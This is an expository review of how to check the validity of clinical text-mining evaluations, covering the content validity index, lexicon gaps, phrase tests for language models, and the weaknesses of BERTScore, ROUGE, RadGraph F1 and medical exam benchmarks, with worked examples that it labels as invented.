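Once a team has a list, it asks judges how relevant each term is. The usual summary is the content validity index. Each judge rates each term from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the index for a term is:

item index = number of judges who rate the term 3 or 4 / number of judges

The index for the whole list is the average of the item indices. A common convention for panels of at least six judges is to keep terms that score 0.78 or more and aim for an average of at least 0.90. Small panels are risky because their judges are more likely to agree by chance. If judges rated terms by tossing a coin, a panel of three would unanimously call a term relevant one time in eight, and a panel of six would do so one time in 64.

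In this invented example, six judges rate five terms for fatigue:

| Term | Ratings | Item index |
|---|---|---|
| exhausted | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| no energy | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| wiped out | 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| sleepy | 3, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| sluggish | 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The average is 0.80. If the team drops "sleepy" and "sluggish", it rises to 0.94, but the lexicon then misses every patient whose nurse wrote only "sleepy". A list containing only the word "fatigue" would probably score 1.00.

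The index is calculated only from terms on the list, so a missing term has no ratings and can't lower the average. High agreement shows that the listed terms belong there, which matters because irrelevant terms produce false alarms, but it isn't evidence that the list is complete.

The same limit applies to other rating schemes. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* describes a lexicon drawn from psychological theory, established questionnaires and 200 chat sessions. Two experts rated the relevance of its phrases from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.14. This supports the phrases in the lexicon, though some may still be poor. The developers' search of three kinds of source before the rating is stronger evidence of coverage.

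Judges can help with completeness if the team gives them a different task. They can write down their own terms before they see the list, or sort the listed terms under each part of the definition to see which parts have few or none. For depression, checking each diagnostic criterion separately would reveal if a list had forty words for sadness and none for agitation.

### Looking for gaps

When two people search separately, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. For constipation, Koleck and colleagues' reviewers both accepted 22 new terms, the first alone accepted another 19, and the second alone accepted another 15. The second reviewer therefore found 22 of the first reviewer's 41 terms, or 54%. If the second reviewer's 37 terms were also 54% of all the terms there were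 to find, the total would be about 69. Together the reviewers found 56, so about 13 would be missing.

The same calculation wrongly implies that no terms were missing for disturbed sleep, where the reviewers agreed on 92 terms and only one of them accepted any others (35). When the team tested the vocabularies on 449 notes that nurses had labelled, the 233-term list for disturbed sleep lacked many terms, including "unable to sleep" and "did not sleep well last night". The calculation requires independent searches, but both reviewers chose from suggestions that the same program had generated from the same starting terms.

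Reading real notes is therefore a much better way to find gaps, and the results here were probably worse than the published scores suggest. Koleck and colleagues define recall in the usual way, but four of their five recall figures are impossible on that definition. For constipation they report 0.83, but finding 40 of the 49 relevant notes would give 0.82, and finding 41 would give 0.84. The published figures for recall, precision and F1 all fit if each is the average of two scores, one for notes with the symptom and one for notes without it. The last two columns show the recall and precision that this interpretation implies for notes with the symptom.

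| Symptom | Terms in final list | Notes with symptom | Published recall | Implied recall | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 79 | 49 | 0.83 | 71% | 59–60% |
| Depressed mood | 718 | 62 | 0.96 | 95% | 82–83% |
| Disturbed sleep | 233 | 77 | 0.81 | 62% | 100% |
| Fatigue | 440 | 84 | 0.97 | 95–96% | 90–92% |
| Palpitations | 155 | 11 | 0.99 | 100% | 50% |

On this reading, the program missed 29 of the 77 notes that mentioned disturbed sleep, and the averaging made the gap look half as large. Koleck and colleagues attribute the vast majority of missed notes to missing terms for sleep and constipation. Several of the missing constipation terms, such as "no BM" (no bowel movement), describe the symptom as the absence of something, which makes them hard to handle for a program that treats "no" as a sign that the patient doesn't have the symptom.

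Adding terms can also create false alarms. The program wrongly flagged notes for fatigue because a patient's pupils were "sluggish" or because a drug "may cause drowsiness". The most common false alarms were negated symptoms, where the word "no" was too far from the symptom for the program to connect them. A longer list would have fixed none of these errors and would probably have added more.

### Testing a model that has no list

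*A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* reports that language models extract symptoms from notes about as well as rules based on the UMLS, and anticipates a time when experts no longer need to build lexicons by hand. But a language model has no list of recognised expressions to inspect, so its coverage is harder to check.

Low and colleagues propose testing the model instead with a list of phrases, which they call a content validity test set. In the first of their two studies, they compiled phrases that clinicians considered highly typical of a concept, gave them to a model one at a time, and counted how many it classified as expressing the concept. A rare expression counts as much as a common one in this test. In an ordinary test set, a classifier for eating problems could miss "anorexia" and still score well if few people in the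 test data used the word.

They compared the results with an ordinary evaluation on two sets of text. One set came from 52,270 conversations on Crisis Text Line, which counsellors had labelled with the issues discussed. For each of the 13 most common issues, such as grief, bullying or self-harm, they used up to 4,000 conversations for training and 600 for testing. Half involved only that issue, and the rest were about other issues. The other set was posts from 11 Reddit forums on similar subjects, and the task was to identify the forum. A forum is a rougher label than a counsellor's judgement, since people who post in a depression forum also write about other things.

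The team tested four kinds of system:

- LIWC, a general-purpose lexicon with 117 categories, whose counts fed a regression model.
- The Suicide Risk Lexicon, which the team also used to predict emergency calls, with its counts fed into the same kind of regression model.
- Construct-text similarity, which splits a text into clauses, converts each clause and a set of reference phrases into vectors, and takes the highest similarity between any clause and any reference phrase. It needs no training. One version had a single reference phrase for each concept and the other had all the typical phrases.
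- Language models that received only instructions. The team ran two small open models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on its own computers for the crisis conversations. It sent only the public Reddit posts to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models are old by now.

The table gives averages across issues, with the result for the worst issue in brackets.

| System | Training texts | Crisis: AUC | Crisis: phrases detected | Reddit: AUC | Reddit: phrases detected |
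|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 100 | 0.69 | 80% (38%) | 0.80 | 86% (56%) |
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 77% (40%) | 0.90 | 88% (70%) |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 99% (91%) | 0.93 | 98% (78%) |
| Similarity, one phrase | 0 | 0.82 | 51% (16%) | 0.79 | 43% (13%) |
| Similarity, all phrases | 0 | 0.82 | 100% (100%) | 0.83 | 84% (53%) |
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 0.61 | 92% (40%) | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 0.82 | 91% (50%) | – | – |
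| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | – | – | 0.91 | 91% (78%) |
| GPT-4o | 0 | – | – | 0.91 | 94% (85%) |

Similarity to a single phrase reached an AUC of 0.82 on the crisis conversations but detected only 51% of the typical phrases. Gemma 2B detected 92% of the phrases, but its AUC was 0.61, not far above guessing, and for at least one issue it was below 0.50. Low and colleagues conclude that a method can do well on criterion validity and poorly on content validity, or the reverse, and that an evaluation based only on labels would not reveal this.

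Detection rates also varied widely between issues, which the averages do not show. Gemma 7B detected 91% of phrases overall but only half of those for its worst issue. A service using the model would need to know which issue that was.

### How far to trust the phrase test

The test phrases came from the Suicide Risk Lexicon, which was also the basis of some of the systems compared. The similarity method with all phrases used the test phrases as its reference, so on the crisis data it compared each phrase with itself and was guaranteed to score 100%. (Its 84% on Reddit is hard to explain if the reference phrases were the same there, so the two versions must have differed in some way.) The regression model based on the lexicon had a similar advantage, since every test phrase was certain to match an entry.

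The language models also had some advantages. *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* reports that GPT-4 turbo, a close relative of GPT-4o, drafted the lexicon before clinicians checked it. The instructions that Low and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini included examples for each concept, such as "anorexia", "bulimia" and "purging" for eating disorders. "Anorexia" is also their standard example of a highly typical phrase, but recognising a word that appears in the instructions does not show that a model covers the concept.

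A simple check would be to split the phrases at random, build the reference from one half and test on the other. A better one would use phrases from people who had never seen the lexicon, such as a second group of clinicians or people who had contacted a crisis line. That would also partly address the problem of missing terms, which the phrase test shares with the content validity index. The phrase test omits any expression that neither GPT-4 turbo nor the clinicians thought of.

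Testing phrases in isolation also inflates the values that both lexicon methods produce, because they divide the number of matches by the length of the text. One mention of "anorexia" gives a value of 0.002 in a 500-word conversation but a value of 1 when the word stands alone, which is far outside the range in the regression model's training data. This may help explain how LIWC detected 80% of the phrases after training on just 100 conversations. It is also a reason to doubt that the lexicon methods would detect the same phrase in a long conversation.

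Low and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity method doesn't account for negation, so "I don't feel lonely" would score about the same as "I feel lonely". Their phrase test can't detect this fault because it uses phrases without negation or other context. Context is also needed to tell real suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration, which is partly why the researchers in the smartphone study read all 8,247 entries that their lexicon had flagged in one group of teenagers.

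Low and colleagues suggest placing each phrase in several sentences written by a language model. These would be most informative in contrasting sets. For "panic attack", a set might include "I had a panic attack last night", "I've never had a panic attack", "my sister gets panic attacks" and "I nearly had a panic attack when I saw the bill". The definition of the concept determines the right answer for each sentence, and a phrase would count as covered only if the model being tested got the whole set right. Inserting the sentences into real conversations of normal length would also deal with the problem of length.

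The most serious weakness is that Low and colleagues report only how many phrases each system detected. A program that returned "yes" for every phrase would detect 100% of them. Gemma 2B's results are what one would expect from a model that returns "yes" too readily, though they don't prove it. Suppose two systems for detecting eating disorders each receive 100 phrases about eating disorders and 100 about grief. The first flags 92 of the eating disorder phrases and 85 of the grief phrases, while the second flags 75 and 5. The first would score higher on the phrase test, but the second is much better at telling the two subjects apart.

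Low and colleagues already have a list of phrases for each issue, and they say the lists are meant to check that the right model detects a phrase and the others don't. To test whether the others don't, they would only have to run each model on the other issues' lists and report the false alarms. The lists for unrelated issues would give the clearest result, because some issues, such as self-harm and suicide, share so much vocabulary that a model could reasonably flag both.

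The choice of cut-off also affects the comparison, because the share of phrases detected depends on the score above which a system flags a text, whereas AUC depends only on how the system ranks the texts. Low and colleagues warn that their similarity scores are uncalibrated and that 0.5 may not be the best cut-off. A lower one might have raised the 51% considerably, but with more false alarms. To compare systems fairly, an evaluator could set each cut-off so that the system wrongly flags, say, 10% of ordinary conversations, and then count the phrases it detects.

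The LIWC result is therefore the best evidence that the two kinds of validity can diverge, because a shared source does not explain it. As the training data grew from 100 to 4,000 conversations, LIWC's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.82, while the share of phrases it detected fell from 80% to 77%. More training evidently made the model better at sorting typical conversations without widening the range of expressions it recognised.

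Even with these checks, a good result would apply only to the kind of text the phrases came from. "Anorexia" nearly always means an eating disorder on a crisis line, but in a cancer ward's notes it usually means loss of appetite. A model that flagged every instance as an eating disorder would score perfectly on Low and colleagues' phrase but mislabel most of the patients on the ward.

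## BERTScore and other measures of semantic similarity

Labels and phrase lists suit systems that choose among fixed answers. For summaries and other free text, an exact match with a reference text is too strict a test. In *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pathologist writing "Adenocarcinoma is invasive" and a model writing "Invasive adenocarcinoma", which a program that requires identical text would mark wrong. Similarity measures give partial credit instead. However, a text can resemble the reference without being correct, and how well similarity indicates correctness varies a lot between tasks.

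### Counting shared words

The older measures count the words that the system's text shares with the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of word sequences in the system's text that also occur in the reference. It usually does this for sequences of one to four words, combines the results as a geometric mean, and penalises very short texts. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, mostly calculates the share of the reference's words that the system's text contains. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

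In the pathology example, the model's answer contains two of the reference's three words, so ROUGE-1 recall is 67%. The texts share no pair of neighbouring words, so ROUGE-2 is zero. Word-overlap metrics can also score a wrong text higher than a right one. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

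Some clinical errors do not change a note's word count. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes tests on notes of the kind that software drafts from recorded consultations. In one test, the team moved a sentence from the assessment and plan into the patient's history and changed nothing else. ROUGE-1 did not change, even though a reader could then mistake a plan for something that had already happened. Deleting text at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081, so the measure does respond to some damage.

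### How BERTScore works

BERTScore replaces exact matches between words with degrees of similarity. Zhang and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Use a language model such as BERT to turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound get different vectors.
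3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way.
4. For each token in the reference, keep its highest similarity to any token in the system's text. The average of these values is called recall.
5. For each token in the system's text, keep its highest similarity to any token in the reference. The average of these values is called precision.
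6. Take the harmonic mean of the two, which is the BERTScore F1.

BERTScore precision, recall and F1 share their names with classification metrics but are different quantities. They are calculated without classifying anything as correct or incorrect, so a BERTScore F1 of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of a summary is correct.

Users can add two refinements. One gives rare words more weight, using a quantity called inverse document frequency (idf):

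idf of a word = −log(share of reference texts that contain the word)

The other rescales the result. Cosine similarities from these models tend to fall in a narrow range, so even unrelated texts can score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues measured the average score *b* for a million random pairs of sentences and proposed reporting:

rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Rescaling doesn't change how texts rank, but it makes a single score easier to interpret. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, reports a BERTScore of 0.95 for generated brain scan reports but warns that the figure is "not interpretable without baselines". The score could be excellent or little better than that of a report about another patient.

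### A contradiction that scores high

Suppose the reference text is "small left effusion" (an effusion is a collection of fluid, here around the lung) and the system writes "no left effusion". The similarities in this example are invented. Rows are words in the reference, columns are words in the system's text, and bold marks the best match.

| | no | left | effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | **0.70** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
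| left | 0.42 | **0.95** | 0.50 |
| effusion | 0.45 | 0.52 | **0.93** |

Recall is (0.70 + 0.95 + 0.93) / 3, or 0.86. Precision uses the same three best matches, so it is also 0.86, and so is F1. Two of the three pairs match almost perfectly. The third pair, "small" and "no", scores 0.70 because both words often come before a finding, although replacing one with the other reverses the meaning here.

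Now suppose another system writes "minor fluid on the left", which is correct. The best matches for the three reference words are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.75, so recall is 0.83. The extra words "on" and "the" have no good match, which lowers precision to 0.69.

| System's text | Agrees with reference? | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no left effusion | No | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| minor fluid on the left | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 |

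BERTScore greatly narrows the gap between the two texts, but the wrong one still scores higher. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.50 would give the wrong text 0.72 and the other 0.51.

Weighting words by rarity makes the problem worse here. Radiologists write "no" in most reports, so it gets a low weight. If 80 of 100 reference texts contain "no", 40 contain "effusion", 30 contain "left" and 20 contain "small", the weighting raises the contradictory text's score from 0.86 to 0.88.

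Measures based on BERT can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) describes a translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" and got a BERTScore of 0.85, while a correct version that used "cheerfulness" got 0.79. Opposites tend to occur in similar contexts, and language models learn their vectors from context. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) cites a test by Leung and colleagues in which measures based on BERT gave high similarity scores to 20 pairs of sentences that differed by a negation.

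The clearest clinical evidence comes from *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of reports on spine scans. The team edited reports in controlled ways and recorded how far BERTScore fell:

| Edit | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 6.6% |
| Superficial change of structure | 11.5% |
| Reversed negation | 6.6% |
| Swapped anatomical location | 5.3% |
| Exchanged terminology | 5.5% |

A reader could not tell from a 6% fall in the score whether the system had used different words or reported a finding that wasn't there. *ReEvalMed* (2025) is more favourable to BERTScore on style, and found that superficial changes affect it less than they affect BLEU or ROUGE-L. But it too found that BERTScore penalises clinically significant errors too little.

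Length dilutes an error further. In a 100-word report, one match that drops from 1.00 to 0.70 lowers the average by only 0.003, apart from small changes in the vectors of neighbouring words. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C when the record had 36.6 °C. This error turns a normal reading into a fever but changes only a tiny part of the text.

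### The reference text decides what the score means

Even a measure that handled negation perfectly would only compare the system's text with the reference. If the reference omits a finding, a system that reports it loses points, just as the perfect system scores only 0.80 when the labels are faulty.

Faulty references can be common. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists check reports against the X-rays. A report was admissible if it was correct about every clinically important finding. A similarity measure would use the 97 original reports as its standard, but the radiologists judged 30 of them inadmissible. The originals were still much better on average than the software's 970 reports, of which 39% were admissible. But for almost a third of the patients, a higher similarity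 score would mean closer agreement with a report the radiologists had judged inadmissible.

The choice of reference can reverse a result. In *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) collected answers from 28 systems to 100 questions about hospital stays that patients or relatives had posted online. They paired each question with a relevant excerpt from a public database of hospital notes, and a clinician wrote a reference answer of about 75 words. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, whether it used the note properly, and whether it added sound general knowledge.

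Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the 28 systems by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the clinicians' answers as references, the BERTScore ranking had a tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking of how well the systems answered the question, which means the two rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. When the reference was the question and the essential sentences of the note, tau was negative.

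One case suggests why. A relative asked whether the antibiotics given to an 88-year-old woman after a head injury had been necessary. According to the note, an X-ray had shown that she was developing pneumonia. The answer that the students rated lowest for addressing the question stated that no information about the need for antibiotics was available, then referred vaguely to the discharge instructions. Soni and Demner-Fushman found that answers usually got low ratings on this point because they restated the note without answering the question, yet restating the note raises an answer's measured similarity to it.

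The pattern was reversed for judging whether answers used the note. The best measure was SARI, a word-overlap score designed for text simplification, with the note as the reference. Its tau was between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on how the researchers combined the students' ratings. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as quality before choosing the measure or the reference.

### Agreement with human ratings

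BERTScore can be valid only for a particular task, reference and kind of quality. The table compares several studies of it. The figures are Spearman correlations, except for Soni and Demner-Fushman's tau. Spearman correlations are usually higher than tau for the same data. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies and collected the figures in the last two rows from earlier work by Tie and colleagues and by Van Veen and colleagues.

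| Study | Texts | What people rated | Compared across | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and Demner-Fushman | Answers to patients | Answers the question | 28 systems | 0.56 (tau) | 0.44 (tau, ROUGE-1) |
| Vasilev and colleagues | Summaries of records | Relevance | 180 summaries | 0.57 | 0.46 (ROUGE-L) |
| Vasilev and colleagues | Summaries of records | Freedom from invented content | 180 summaries | 0.23 | 0.19 (ROUGE-L) |
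| Kontogeorgis and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports | Admissibility | 97 patients | 0.47 | 0.27 (BLEU) |
| Tie and colleagues | Conclusions of PET scan reports | Quality | Single texts | 0.41 | 0.41 (BLEU) |
| Van Veen and colleagues | Clinical summaries | Correctness | Single texts | 0.18 | 0.16 (ROUGE-L) |

BERTScore usually does somewhat better than counting words, though it did no better on PET reports. Van Veen and colleagues' other results were just as low, at 0.18 for completeness and 0.24 for conciseness. Du and colleagues conclude that no automatic measure in the studies they reviewed correlated strongly with human evaluation.

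Disagreement between raters limits how highly any measure can correlate with their scores. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's study, all three students gave the same rating for answering the question only 40% of the time. Kappa was 0.35 for answering the question, 0.22 for use of the note and 0.16 for general knowledge. But disagreement can't explain the lowest correlations in the table. If raters' mistakes are independent, a measure that tracked true quality perfectly would correlate with one rater's scores at the square root of the correlation between two raters. For that limit to be as low as 0.2, the correlation between raters would have to be only 0.04, close to what guessing would produce.

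The most worrying result in the table is for invented content, which appeared in about 29% of the summaries in Vasilev and colleagues' study. A correlation with a yes/no rating can't reach 1, but at that frequency a perfect measure could have reached about 0.79. BERTScore reached only 0.23. A measure can follow general quality reasonably well and still be poor at detecting the fault that matters most to patients.

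The correlation of 0.47 for chest X-rays has a different limitation, because Kontogeorgis and colleagues calculated it from each patient's average scores over ten reports written by one model. BERTScore tended to be higher for patients whose X-rays the model described well. Some of this may be due to normal X-rays, which are easier to describe and which radiologists report in stock phrases. A hospital choosing the best of ten drafts for one patient would need to know whether BERTScore can distinguish between reports for the same patient, which the averages can't show.

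### Ranking systems and judging single texts

When evaluators compare systems, they average scores over many texts, which removes much of the noise. Suppose system A writes slightly better summaries than system B, which raises its BERTScore by 0.02 on average, while individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 for reasons unrelated to quality, such as word choice. If the evaluator compares one summary from each system, A's has the higher score only 56% of the time. With 100 summaries from each, A has the higher average 92% of the time.

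This works only for noise that differs from text to text. If A always writes in a style unlike the reference's, and this lowers its score by 0.03 on every summary, B will have the higher average by 0.01. More data then makes the wrong ranking look more certain. B ranks first 76% of the time with 100 summaries and 99% of the time with 1,000. Systems fine-tuned on one hospital's reports have this kind of advantage whenever the references come from the same hospital.

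The original tests of BERTScore, on machine translation, show the effects of averaging. For translation into English, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of about 0.99 with human scores for whole systems in six of seven languages. The exception was Turkish, at 0.50, which had only five systems. For single sentences, the correlation (tau) ranged from 0.26 to 0.55. The two coefficients are on different scales, but that does not explain most of such a wide gap.

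A high correlation between BERTScore and human ratings across systems doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked system is the best. Zhang and colleagues made thousands of artificial systems by mixing the output of real ones, drew 100 at a time, and checked whether BERTScore and people chose the same winner. They agreed in 82% of draws for translation from German but in only 17.5% for translation from Czech, even though the correlation for the Czech systems was 0.98. BERTScore could separate good systems from bad ones but not the best from the nearly best, which is the comparison a buyer with a shortlist has to make.

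The best version of BERTScore also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F1, but for image captions its correlation with human judgement across 12 systems was only 0.32, compared with 0.89 for recall.

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*. They work at the same Moscow centre as Vasilev and colleagues and appear to have used the same 180 summaries by six models. The table gives each model's averages in order of expert rating.

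| Model | Relevance, rated 1 to 5 | BERTScore | Summaries without invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 3 | 3.27 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 4 | 3.57 | 0.76 | 73% |
| 5 | 3.80 | 0.77 | 70% |
| 6 | 3.83 | 0.77 | 90% |

The table omits the models' names because most of these expert ratings appear under different models in the two papers, so the columns must be mislabelled in at least one of them. Borisov and colleagues' key also reverses the scale for invented content, but the other paper's version of the ratings makes the direction clear.

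Borisov and colleagues conclude that automatic measures are poorly suited to their task, partly because they had no ideal summaries and had to use the source records as the reference. (Vasilev and colleagues, by contrast, describe references written by clinicians.) Borisov and colleagues' own averages are more encouraging. Average BERTScores rank the six models in the same order as the experts' ratings of relevance, with a tie at the top, and this agreement would happen by chance about once in 360 times. The scores span only 0.05, but that doesn't matter for ranking.

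Models 5 and 6 have the same BERTScore and almost the same relevance, but 30% of model 5's summaries contained invented content, compared with 10% of model 6's. BERTScore doesn't reveal this difference, which should probably decide a hospital's choice between the two.

Human rankings also become more stable with averaging. When Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only one student's rating for each answer, the ranking of systems by how well they answered the question still had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking from all three students. This figure is slightly inflated because the one rating is among the three. It also can't rule out a bias the students share. If medical students tend to prefer confident answers and experienced clinicians don't, adding more students would not correct the ranking.

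### Comparing extracted findings with RadGraph F1

Radiology researchers often use RadGraph F1, which compares facts instead of wording. The RadGraph software extracts the findings in a report, such as "effusion", and the relations between them, such as which lung the effusion is in. RadGraph F1 is the overlap between what the software extracts from the system's report and from the reference. In the invented example, the measure should distinguish an effusion that is present from one that is absent, if the software processes "no" correctly.

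Tests with deliberate errors suggest that this is an advantage. *CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted factual errors into reports on CT scans. BERTScore fell by about 0.02 and RadGraph F1 by 0.40 when a report contained several errors. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat if BERTScore wasn't rescaled. If unrelated reports scored 0.85, a fall of 0.02 would be 13% of the usable range, which is still a weak response to several errors.

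Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, calculated BERTScore and RadGraph F1 for the RadVLM model's reports on 3,000 chest X-rays. The correlation between the two measures was 0.18. In a regression, a rise of 0.10 in BERTScore was associated with a rise of only about 0.03 in RadGraph F1.

The low correlation is weak evidence that BERTScore ignores clinical facts, because the study applied the two measures to different text. It applied RadGraph F1 to the findings section, which describes the image in detail, and BERTScore to the impression, the short conclusion. A report can describe an image well and summarise it badly, so comparing the measures on the same section would reveal more about BERTScore. The result is still good evidence that a convincing conclusion doesn't guarantee accurate findings, which was Alzughaibi's main question.

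RadGraph F1 cannot serve as the deciding criterion either. *GREEN* (2024), which introduces a rival measure, describes RadGraph F1's correlation with radiologists' evaluations as low. Alzughaibi cites earlier work in which both RadGraph F1 and BERTScore had a tau of 0.51 to 0.53 with radiologists' error scores. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, RadGraph F1 correlated 0.37 with the radiologists' judgements and BERTScore 0.47, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Of the 14 measures they tested, the GREEN score, which uses a language model to count clinically significant errors, performed best, at 0.70. An F1 based on CheXbert, software that labels reports for a fixed list of findings, performed worst, at −0.13. Extracting facts is therefore not enough to make a measure valid. The CheXbert measure counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each,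 although only the first is likely to harm the patient.

The extraction software also makes mistakes, with an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 on radiologists' reports. It would make the same mistakes in a word-for-word copy of the reference as in the reference itself, so the copy would score 1.00. Alzughaibi's inference from the software's F1 that even a faithful report can't reach 1.00 therefore isn't quite right. A faithful report in different words would lose points, though, so RadGraph F1 partly rewards similar wording too.

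Alzughaibi also had a radiologist read 100 of the reports. About six put a finding on the wrong side, and about five turned a negative into a positive or the reverse. These figures are rough because they come from a single reader, but they show why correlations are a poor guide to safety. If 5% of reports contain a reversed finding, a measure could miss every one and still correlate well with overall quality across the other 95%.

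### A cut-off for pathology answers

Some teams use a BERTScore cut-off to classify each text as correct or incorrect. Rajaganapathy and colleagues did this with 7,774 cancer pathology reports from the Mayo Clinic, in which pathologists had also filled in a structured list of items such as tumour size and which side the tumour was on. The team fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, to fill in 22 of these items from the narrative text. They compared the model's answers with the pathologists' by hand, using 100 reports for each item, and marked each answer right or wrong. The correlation between BERTScore and these marks was 0.64. The team set the cut-off at 0.85 and counted every answer above it as correct, which gave an average accuracy of 77%.

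This is much better practice than reporting a raw score, because someone has checked what the number means for this task. The task also favours BERTScore, because the answers are short and the fine-tuned model has learned the pathologists' wording. The model's median score was 1.00, so at least half of its answers must have matched the reference exactly or almost exactly.

The cut-off still passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones, which distorts the resulting accuracy in the same way as the reported share of patients in the goals-of-care trial. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers pass.

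| True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

At a true accuracy of 75% the two kinds of error cancel out, so the cut-off looks well calibrated. It overestimates the model's accuracy below that level and underestimates it above. Measured differences between models are only 60% of their true size. Rajaganapathy and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 81% for short reports and 69% for long ones. With these invented rates, the true gap between short and long reports would be 20 points instead of 12. A team that knows what share of right and wrong answers pass the cut-off can correct for this, as long as the rates are the same for the texts it wants to score.

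They may well differ for another model. Llama 2 without fine-tuning averaged between 0.67 and 0.70 on every item, so nearly all its answers would fail at 0.85. Many were probably wrong, but a model that answers in a full sentence where the pathologist wrote two words will have low precision even when it is right. Rajaganapathy and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the answers by hand when they compared their model with GPT-4o on 40 outside notes. Each model did better on two of the four items.

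The rates probably also differ between items. "Left" and "right" are opposites that occur in the same contexts, and two tumour sizes may differ by one digit, whereas a wrong tumour type often looks quite unlike the correct one. The team had 100 answers for each item and could have checked the cut-off separately for each. The cut-off of 0.85 also applies only to one version of BERTScore. With another language model, or after rescaling, the same answers would get different scores, and the team would have to repeat the manual comparison.

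Within those limits, the cut-off is useful for development. The team can retrain the model, score thousands of new answers in minutes, and get a fair idea of whether accuracy has improved. But passing it doesn't justify entering a particular answer in a patient's record. The cut-off can't be applied in routine use anyway, because BERTScore needs the pathologist's own answer for comparison, and the software is meant to spare the pathologist from writing one.

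## Whether medical benchmarks, rating scales and AI judges are themselves valid

Benchmarks, rating scales and language models that grade other models need checking, just as a BERTScore cut-off does, because developers and hospitals treat their scores as measures of knowledge, quality or safety. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US licensing exams.

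### Matching exam questions to hospital cases

Developers often present a high MedQA score as evidence that a model has medical knowledge. If so, the model should also be able to apply that knowledge to real patients. Alaa and colleagues tested this with records from a large academic hospital:

1. They took the correct answer to each exam question and classed it as a drug or a diagnosis.
2. They looked up its code in a standard vocabulary, RxNorm for drugs and SNOMED for diagnoses.
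3. They used the code to find ten progress notes that mentioned the drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors record their conclusions and next steps.
4. They compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matched patients.

They also calculated α, a model's accuracy on the patients matched to questions it had answered correctly. The last column of the table, accuracy after a wrong exam answer, can be calculated from the other three.

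| Model | Exam accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Hospital accuracy after a correct exam answer (α) | Hospital accuracy after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

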